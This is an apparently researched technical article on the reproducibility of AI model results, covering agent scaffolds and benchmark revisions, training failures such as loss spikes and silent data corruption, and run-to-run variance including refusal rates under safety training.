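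A scaffold is unlikely to make a weak model outscore a strong one, but it can easily change the order of the top models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight closed models, each in two scaffolds, on 54 benchmarks and estimated that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. But those models varied widely in ability, from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) covers only the top of the SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, where six models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between that scaffold and Claude Code.

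### One standard scaffold or the best one for each model?

Testing every model in the same simple scaffold makes differences in score easier to attribute to the models. It is also easier to repeat, and it prevents evaluators from tuning a separate scaffold for each model until the score goes up. However, the same tools may suit some models better than others. Testing each model in its best scaffold gives a better idea of what it can do and of what customers get. But this takes more engineering, and popular scaffolds change constantly, getting more than two releases a day according to Liu and Han.

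The choice of scaffold can decide which model ranks first. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) uses the Terminus-2 scaffold for every model on its public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the percentage of tasks each model solved there with the percentages obtained using Codex and those reported by the models' developers.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
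|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | not tested | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | not tested | 51.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 6.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 when both use Terminus-2, the standard scaffold, but 4.3 points lower in the developers' own figures. Terminus-2 lowers the scores of the smaller GPT models most, with nano scoring almost 15 points lower than it does in Codex.

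Even with Codex, GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower in CAIS's test than OpenAI had reported. CAIS had hidden the projects' history and blocked GitHub. In Gupta and colleagues' test, removing the history lowered GPT-5.4's score by 3.3 points, so hiding it could explain the whole difference if OpenAI used the original containers.

A compromise is to use the same basic scaffold for every model and adapt only the parts that models handle differently. Gupta and colleagues did this with 38 models, and their results matched or exceeded the developers' scores in 61 of 66 comparisons. Epoch AI instead runs most models in its own simple scaffold and publishes separate results for products such as Claude Code and Codex.

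### Benchmarks that change under the same name

People and AI models checked Terminal-Bench 2.0 extensively before its release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, and some tasks had more than one. In 16 tasks, the grader's requirements did not match the instructions. For example, one grader required a database file to stay exactly the same, a requirement the instructions did not mention. Twelve tasks had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page, and eight had unsuitable resources or settings.

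The repaired version, 2.1, came out in May 2026. The pass rate on the task polyglot-c-py rose from 5% to 80%, mainly because the old grader had rejected valid solutions. On another task, overfull-hbox, it fell from 53% to 37%, because a fault had let wrong answers pass. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Most scores rose, and the largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

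The ranking hardly changed. Its Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958. If *d* is the number of places each of *n* agents moves, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, the same total as if twelve agents had each moved two places. No agent moved more than three places. Someone trying to reproduce a version 2.0 score on version 2.1 could therefore miss by 12 points and still get nearly the same ranking.

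A high correlation across 19 agents is weaker evidence about how agents with similar scores rank, because much of the correlation comes from the large gap between the strongest and weakest agents. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 0.3 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, but Fable scores 2.2 points higher when both models run in Terminus-2. Both gaps are within the margins of error, so neither order is reliable.

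In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks had increasingly leaked into training data. By October, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks and removed 89. Claude Opus 5 solved 79.5% of the original set in Gupta and colleagues' scaffold and 99.4% of the revised set in Claude Code. Removing tasks explains at most 11 points of that 19.9-point increase, and only if Opus 5 had failed all 89. The rest must come from the repairs or from differences in the scaffold and settings.

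Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, uses Anthropic's method for setting resources. Its developers ran the tasks with ample headroom, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never need. The developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that every recent model always solved and two whose solutions had become public.

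Testers can now tell from the version number what they need to repeat. If the first number changes, the tasks, instructions or resources are different, and testers need to run the agents again. If the second changes, only the grader is different, so they can regrade saved attempts. If the third changes, old scores remain valid. Version 2.1 changed both instructions and memory limits, so it would have needed a new first number under this rule.

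## How do large training runs fail, and what do the failures leave behind?

Anyone who wanted to rebuild a closed model, instead of testing the finished one, would have to repeat its training run. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 0.88 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%. At each step, the software calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A program called the optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The software also regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages from which training can resume.

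Runs on thousands of chips fail in three main ways. A machine can stop, the loss can suddenly jump, or a chip can return a wrong number without raising an error. Engineers repair the run and carry on, so the finished model depends on the repairs as well as on the original plan.

### Machines that stop

Meta pre-trained Llama 3, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips for 54 days. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), hardware failed about once every 2.78 hours, which works out to roughly 466 failures in that time.

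These failures are easy to notice because the job stops, and the usual repair is to relaunch it from the latest checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes this routine in unusual detail. It is the technical report on six fully open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The institute saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and its software restarted failed jobs automatically. For the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, a restart repeats at most about 250 steps, or about 8 billion tokens. The institute treats restarts as normal operation and uses the word "intervention" only for deliberate changes people made to the configuration, data or code.

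### Detecting a loss spike

A spike is harder to deal with than a crash, because many spikes disappear within a few steps and engineers have to decide whether to go back. To count spikes consistently, *K2-Horizon* measures how unusual each loss is compared with recent ones:

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The rolling median covers the most recent 1% of the run's length. The median absolute deviation is the median distance between the losses in that window and the rolling median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it equivalent to a standard deviation if the losses follow a bell curve. Medians work well here because a few very large losses barely move them. A spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

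In one example from the 375B model, the loss reached 1.07 when the rolling median was 0.89. The reported z of about 15 implies a median absolute deviation of about 0.0081:

z = (1.07 − 0.89) / (1.4826 × 0.0081) = 0.18 / 0.012 ≈ 15

Any loss above about 0.95 would have counted as a spike at that point. This spike lasted one step, and training continued unaffected. A much worse spike began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The institute abandoned that branch at step 84,547 and resumed from step 82,001. The second attempt passed the same steps without trouble.

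The institute used this z-score to analyse the logs afterwards. The live monitor used fixed limits and triggered a rollback if ten consecutive losses all exceeded 0.97 and the largest exceeded 1.2. The one-step jump to 1.07 would not have triggered a rollback.

The table shows the results for all six models. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, further than an ordinary restart. The 375B model has two rows because the institute changed the data mix partway through training.

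| Run | Steps | Spikes on the final path | Spikes on discarded branches | Share discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 5 | 2,072 |
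| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 11 | 3,761 |

For the 375B model, 69% of phase 1 spikes and 35% of phase 2 spikes were on branches the institute discarded, so they never became part of the finished model. The percentages overstate how many separate problems the institute avoided, because a replay that failed at the same place counted as a new spike.

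*K2-Horizon* reports the deepest rollback in each phase but not the total training discarded. By its definition, a rollback discards at least 250 steps, which gives a lower bound. The 29 rollbacks in phase 1 discarded at least 28 × 250 + 4,217 = 11,217 steps, or about 5% of the phase. Those in phase 2 discarded at least 6,261 steps, or 2.6%. Together, the two phases discarded over 580 billion tokens of training, not counting ordinary restarts.

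The institute also found that the size of the gradient gave almost no early warning of a spike. Unusually large gradients made a spike more likely only in the ten steps before it began, when the spike may already have been under way.

The institute's previous model, K2-V2, had 70 billion parameters. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of its spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon runs that kept the learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) at its peak, only 43% to 67% of spikes came that early. In the 0.9B run, where the learning rate fell over time as it had for K2-V2, the share was 91%. The institute suspects that the constant learning rate let spikes continue late into training. The data fit this explanation, but the 0.9B model also saw far fewer tokens and had a smaller vocabulary, so the comparison does not isolate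 the learning rate.

### When going back is not enough

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the 375B model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, higher than the loss of about 12.4 from guessing at random among the 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same step. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next four steps.

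A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. Around step 200,520, the run kept failing and resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times, until a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. The institute deliberately set no limit on such loops in the monitor, because engineers can see from repeated failures which checkpoint needs their attention.

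The replays must have differed, because the spikes began at slightly different steps and one attempt avoided them. A longer rollback may have helped by giving small numerical differences more time to build up, so the run reached the difficult stretch with different weights. If so, someone who repeated the run with the same data and code could see spikes at different steps and need different rollbacks.

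DeepSeek also found rollbacks inadequate when it trained its open-weight V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Rolling back restored the run for a while, but the spikes returned. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, where a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts (6 of 384 in the larger model). The routing seemed to make the extreme values worse.

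DeepSeek's first remedy was anticipatory routing. At step *t*, the model processes the text with its current weights but follows routing choices calculated with the weights from a few steps earlier. This slows training by about 20%, so the software uses it only after a spike, when it rolls training back a short way and turns on anticipatory routing, and later returns to normal training. DeepSeek also limited the values inside each expert, a technique called SwiGLU clamping. SwiGLU multiplies two numbers, a linear part and a gate, so two large values give a very large product. DeepSeek kept the linear part between −10 and 10 and the gate no higher than 10. If both numbers were 100, clamping would reduce their product from 10,000 to about 100. DeepSeek reports that the two techniques kept training stable without reducing performance, but says it does not fully understand why they work.

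*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for one kind of failure, based on small models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters trained at high learning rates. Some runs looked healthy for most of training and then got steadily worse. In these runs, the scores for all tokens had drifted together towards extreme values. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but rounding can erase those differences. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give two tokens probabilities of 73% and 27%. If both scores rise by 1,000, BF16 rounds 1,001 to 1,000, because the numbers it can represent at that size are 4 apart. The two tokens then become equally likely.

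Lower precision in the output layer made the smallest model fail earlier, while FP32 kept it stable for the whole experiment. Using a different optimiser for that layer also prevented the failure. Brief spikes follow a different pattern. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that skipping the text that triggered them and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the next spikes. This matches DeepSeek's experience, but spikes in models a thousand times larger may have a different cause.

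### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces a wrong number without raising an error. Error-correcting codes in memory chips fix many errors but do not check the arithmetic. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Google's team that such faults could affect the training of its closed Gemini models every one to two weeks. Meta reported six incidents in the 54 days of Llama 3 training, a count that leaves out any that nobody noticed. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts these six at 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions.

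Engineers look for infinite or undefined values, sudden changes in the loss, or calculations that give a different answer when repeated. The usual next step, according to Lockwood's *Silent data corruption*, is to go back to a checkpoint and see whether the problem recurs. If it does, the model or the data is the more likely cause. The test is less conclusive when replays differ for other reasons, as they did at step 199,538. This is one reason DeepSeek wanted deterministic kernels for training.

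Finding the faulty chip can be difficult too. ByteDance's engineers found that the standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective chips. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) explains that many faults appear only as chips age and only with particular data, so a chip can pass a general test and fail on the real workload. The paper's diagnosis system reruns the exact training step that went wrong, and ByteDance has used it to deal with 40 incidents.

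Researchers introduce faults deliberately to measure the damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped individual bits during matrix multiplications on a single chip. Flips in the sign or fraction of a number had no noticeable effect on the loss, but flips in the exponent did. In BF16, flipping the last fraction bit of 0.01 changes it by less than 1%, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

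Most errors in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, caused at most a brief spike. Errors in the backward pass, where the software calculates the gradient, did more damage because they went straight into the weights. More frequent faults also did more damage. For a model with 60 million parameters, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 both without faults and with faults in one step per thousand. It rose to 4.33 with faults in one step per hundred, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with faults in every step.

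Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard, can make these faults worse. When the gradient's overall size exceeds a limit, clipping shrinks the whole gradient by multiplying it by the limit divided by that size. If one corrupted value makes the size infinite, the multiplier is zero and the software discards the entire gradient. In a run spread over thousands of chips, one faulty chip could waste that step's work on all of them.

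Altenbernd and colleagues then built a detector that compares the size of each weight update with the previous one, taking account of jumps in the gradient. If the change looks abnormal, the detector recalculates the step. It slowed training by about 1%. The table shows the loss after 10,000 steps.

| Model size | No faults | Faults, no detector | Faults, with recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
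| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, the models ended up 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind. The faults in the test were far more frequent than real ones, so the test overstates the likely damage. It also overstates how well the repair works, because the faults were turned off during recalculation, whereas a chip with a lasting defect might repeat the mistake.

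Xia and colleagues studied which errors persist in two models with 124 and 135 million parameters. Errors in most parts of the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that faded over the following steps. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Monitoring the loss would therefore be most likely to miss the errors that do lasting harm.

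Their protection system calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results, and it checks for unusual changes in the size of values elsewhere in the forward pass. During the backward pass, it multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵, then divides them by the same factor. The larger numbers have more of their high exponent bits set to 1, so a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it. On models with the Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B designs, the system kept the final loss within 0.001 of the fault-free run and slowed training by 1.65% and 6.76%, respectively.

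Xia and colleagues also tested a detector modelled on the one from Altenbernd and colleagues. When each fault corrupted only ten numbers in the Llama model, the detector removed just over a third of the rise in loss. Complete recovery in one fault-injection test is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch other kinds of fault.

### When the sampling and training software disagree

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the tokens in well-rewarded answers more likely. Usually, a fast serving program such as vLLM writes the answers, then separate training software recalculates the probability of each token and updates the weights. The two programs should get the same probabilities from the same weights, but they use different kernels. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026)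 adds that they may use different number formats or round at different points in the calculation.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from the open-weight Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the serving program picked "that", while the training software gave its highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break. Differences this consequential are rare. In a run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap between the two programs was small, but for a few tokens one program's probability was almost 2.7 times the other's (a difference of nearly 1 in natural log).

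These gaps between the serving and training software distort training because the standard update assumes that the answers came from the training software's probabilities. Suppose the serving software picks a token 20% of the time, but the training software would pick it 10% of the time. The token then appears in the training data twice as often as the update assumes, so its rewards get twice the proper weight. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls this a biased gradient. It also identifies a deployment gap, because training improves the model as the training software runs it, but users get the model as the serving software runs it.

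To isolate the effect, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a serving program that matches the training software bit for bit. The paper compares two runs that trained Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems, one using VeXact and the other vLLM. The vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on a separate set of competition problems. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on the competition problems.

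They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that makes several updates from each batch of answers. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and probabilities recalculated by the training software, it eventually collapsed almost to zero. With vLLM's own probabilities, it fell only to about 0.4. In the run that collapsed, the usual measure of how far the model has moved from its previous version stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

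*FP8-RL* (2026) lists several remedies. One is to multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 10% / 20% = 0.5 in the example above, and to cap extreme ratios. This corrects the gradient but leaves the deployment gap. Another, for mixture-of-experts models, is to have the training software reuse the serving program's choice of experts. Developers can also run both programs in FP16, which has three more fraction bits than BF16, or use the same kernels in both. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes as training proceeds and proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals.

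The serving program is therefore part of the recipe for reproducing a reinforcement-learning result. A run that uses the published data, algorithm and starting weights could still collapse because of software that the published description does not mention.

### How much do repairs change the finished model?

Nobody knows what failures leave behind in pre-training at the largest scale. The institute did not train a second 375B model without the rollbacks, which would have cost about as much as the first. *K2-V2* explains that the institute rolled back only after wide spikes in the loss because those sometimes hurt performance on later tasks, but it gives no figures. Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. During a later stage of training, the 3.7B K2-Horizon model's scores fell at one checkpoint by about 28 percentage points on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 15 on the mathematics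 test GSM8K, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the institute tested.

Small models provide more direct evidence. Altenbernd and colleagues found that every run with injected faults ended with different weights from the fault-free run, even when the loss was the same. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, Xia and colleagues found that the unprotected Llama model's loss was 0.017 higher than the fault-free model's, but the two models agreed on the most likely next token at 94.2% of positions. The protected model agreed with the fault-free model at 99.1% of positions, and ordinary numerical variation may explain some of the remaining difference. A repair can therefore restore the loss almost exactly and still leave a different model. Neither experiment shows whether the changes would matter on a benchmark or in a conversation.

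A published recipe usually describes the planned run, with its data, learning rate and number of steps. The K2-Horizon recipe lists 210,000 steps for phase 1 and 240,000 for phase 2, but those numbers don't show the 40 rollbacks. Developers also change their plans during a run. The institute had intended to lower K2-V2's learning rate to zero, but when the weights almost stopped changing near the end, it went back to a small constant rate. A recipe without a log of such decisions leaves out part of how the developer made the model.

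Closed developers disclose much less, though OpenAI has discussed some of the problems with GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained the model on exactly the same software and hardware set-up as GPT-4. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes a bug in a PyTorch function that adds numbers. The bug caused silent errors and took extensive work to find. According to ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, it appeared rarely but consistently throughout the run, and OpenAI kept improving both the training method and the systems during that time. To reproduce the run, an outsider with the original data and the final code would also need to know which steps ran before each change.

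## Would the same recipe produce the same model twice?

Even with a complete log of a training run, an outsider would probably not get the same model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a small, one-billion-parameter model twice with the same code, data, data order and starting weights. They gave the original and both copies the same safety training and tested them on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which try to get round that training. Refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.844 between these pretraining runs, compared with 0.985 between models built on a single pretraining run. Runs with entirely different seeds correlated at 0.814, so using the same seed made the models only slightly more alike.

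The two copies ran on the same type of chip with the same software, yet they differed from each other almost as much as from the original. The remaining cause is nondeterminism in the chips' arithmetic. A rounding difference while a model is answering a question affects one answer, but a rounding difference during training changes the weights that every later step starts from.

A new run would normally also start from different random weights and shuffle the data into a different order. The random seed determines both, and no seed is more correct than another. A released model is therefore one draw from a distribution of models the same recipe could have produced.

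Measuring that distribution means paying for the run several times. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is

C ≈ 6ND

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters ten times, on 210 billion tokens each time. That is about 8.8 × 10²¹ operations per run, or 15,000 hours on an A100 chip according to Chang and colleagues. A single run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 11,000 times as much computing.

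Luck in training doesn't affect every claim about a model. A benchmark score describes the model people use, however lucky the run was. But a developer who says that a new dataset, method or safety treatment made one model better than another is making a claim about the recipe. The gap between their scores depends on both the recipe and the luck of the two runs. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of *s*, it gives the gap a standard deviation of √2 × *s*.

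### Repeated pretraining runs

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. Models of the same size had similar accuracy, but their individual answers agreed only moderately. The paper measures this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

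κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and the answers are spread evenly over them, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Two models can therefore have the same score and still give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

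Only two of the fifty runs had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were at the largest size, and they were the only runs with loss spikes. This suggests that some of the variation between seeds comes from failures during training.

Madaan and colleagues' ten runs are larger, but they differ only in their starting weights. The table shows how much their final scores varied. The last column is 1.96 × √2 × *s*, where *s* is the standard deviation. Two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than this about 5% of the time.

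| Benchmark | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Gap that luck exceeds 5% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 4.9 |
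| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 5.7 |

If a model trained on a new dataset scored 4 points higher on HumanEval in a single pair of runs, the dataset might have had no effect. A 1-point gain on HellaSwag would be much stronger evidence that the dataset helped.

### Which benchmarks can separate a better recipe from a lucky run?

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for benchmarks on which real differences between models are large compared with random variation. They define two quantities:

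signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained with similar amounts of computing

noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last checkpoints of one training run

Variation between checkpoints can substitute for variation between runs, and it takes less compute to measure. To test this substitute, Heineman and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model 20 times, ten times with different starting weights and ten times with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were also noisy between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order).

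The table compares models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. TriviaQA and MMLU test general knowledge, Minerva MATH tests mathematics, and MBPP tests simple programming.

| Benchmark | Signal, 1.5B | Noise, 1.5B | Ratio, 1.5B | Signal, 32B | Noise, 32B | Ratio, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.180 | 0.005 | 39.8 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 8.2 |
| TriviaQA | 0.411 | 0.015 | 28.2 | 0.064 | 0.002 | 27.2 |
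| MMLU | 0.139 | 0.010 | 14.5 | 0.061 | 0.012 | 5.2 |
| Minerva MATH | 0.568 | 0.250 | 2.3 | 0.409 | 0.040 | 10.2 |
| MBPP | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.047 | 3.6 |

MBPP was almost useless for comparing the 1.5B models. The best and worst differed by 22% of the average score, while a single model's score had a standard deviation of 25% between checkpoints.

The signal-to-noise ratio matters because developers usually choose a dataset by training small models on each candidate and assuming the ranking will hold for a large model. Heineman and colleagues tested this with 25 datasets. Benchmarks with a higher ratio more often gave the same ranking for small models as for models with one billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this.

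Adding questions does not always help, since a selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full benchmark. Changing the measure often helped more. A tester can use the probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. For models with one billion parameters, this raised the ratio on MBPP from 2.0 to 41.8. Outsiders can rarely do the same with a closed model, because its API would have to return the probability of text the model did not write.

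### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety

The later stages of training are cheaper, so researchers repeat them more often. *MLToolBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter agent to develop machine-learning software. With a standard reward, the agent succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks across three seeds. The paper's new method scored 20.8 points higher on average, far more than the choice of seed could explain. On tasks unlike those in training, the advantage fell to 5.0 points, but every run with the new method still beat every run with the standard reward.

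Smaller gains are harder to attribute to a method. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. Its method averaged 42.8% over five seeds, compared with 40.4% for a competing method, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A researcher who ran each method once could have found a gap of almost zero or of more than 4 points.

The error bar that papers usually quote reflects the limited number of test questions and treats the model as fixed, so it does not cover variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. In Madaan and colleagues' pretraining runs, the variation was generally well below the usual margin of error. The usual error bar is therefore a poor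 guide to how much a second run would differ, and it can be too small or too large.

Experiments like these also tend to start every seed from the same pretrained model, so they leave out variation from pretraining. To include it, Chang and colleagues' main experiment used models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. Each model then received the same safety training under two different seeds, making 150 models in total. The table shows how closely two models' refusal rates matched on individual prompts.

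| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different seed for safety training | 0.984 |
| Same dataset, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different datasets and pretraining runs | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed had a much larger effect than also changing the dataset. A safety test on one model may therefore poorly predict which prompts a retrained version would refuse, even with the same data and safety training.

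The dataset mattered more for how often a model refused overall. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in that rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though the margins of error are wide. A single model's rate was typically 3.4 points away from the average for its dataset, and the datasets' averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so comparing one model from each of two datasets ranked the datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Training three models on each dataset and averaging their rates would reduce the typical error to 2.0 points.

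Developers who credit new safety data for a change in refusals are often comparing only two models. If frontier models varied as much as these small ones, the gap between two models from the same recipe would have a standard deviation of almost 5 points. Developers have usually changed other parts of the recipe too.

### Would frontier models vary less?

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The largest models in the repeated pretraining runs described here have 7 billion parameters, and the largest in the repeated reinforcement-learning runs have 35 billion.

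Larger models may vary less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters, but no more than about 0.5 at 32 billion. Heineman and colleagues also found that noise fell with size on most benchmarks. Developers can also predict some properties of a large run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan says Anthropic can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such forecasts would not work well if luck strongly affected overall ability.

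But Heineman and colleagues measured noise within a run and divided it by the average score. Larger models score higher, so this ratio falls even if the variation in points stays the same. The differences between models also shrank. On HellaSwag they shrank faster than the noise, so the benchmark became worse at separating models.

Behaviour can also be unpredictable even when the average is predictable. Chang and colleagues found no steady trend in refusals as models grew. The correlation between pretraining runs on the same dataset was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion. Frontier runs involve rollbacks and changes of plan that small experiments mostly avoid, and a second run might need different ones.

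Average scores on large benchmarks probably vary less between frontier runs than between small ones, but there is much less reason to assume this about individual answers or refusals.

### Rebuilding a method from its description

Differences between seeds matter less if the published description leaves out something important. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, began with an attempt to match a DeepSeek result. DeepSeek had trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning and reported 47% on AIME'24. The DAPO team started from the same model and used a plain version of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had published, but reached only 30%.

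GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward *r* with the others:

advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then uses the advantage instead of the raw reward. The team found several problems with the plain version and added five changes, one after another.

| Version | What the change does | AIME'24 score (%) |
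|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| + Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit instead of penalising them | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38 |
| + Soft overlong punishment | Increases the penalty gradually as an answer nears the limit | 41 |
| + Token-level loss | Gives every token the same weight, so long answers count for more | 42 |
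| + Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50 |

Clip-Higher raises the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. The usual limit is 1.2 times the old value, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Under that limit, the model soon stopped exploring and gave nearly identical answers to some questions, so the team raised the limit to 1.28. Dynamic sampling deals with questions the model can't learn from. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, none is better than the average, so every advantage is zero.

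The final version beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. This does not show what DeepSeek did, because two different recipes can reach similar scores. The paper suggests that DeepSeek's report may have omitted critical details, but the team found its own solutions and could not check them against DeepSeek's.

The gain from each change is also uncertain. The team averaged 32 attempts at each problem, but if single attempts vary as much as Hochlehnert and colleagues found, the average would still have a standard error of about 0.9 to 2.7 points. Chance could explain the steps of 1 to 3 points in the middle of the table, even before allowing for a different training seed. It is much less likely to explain the 17-point gap between plain GRPO and DeepSeek's result.

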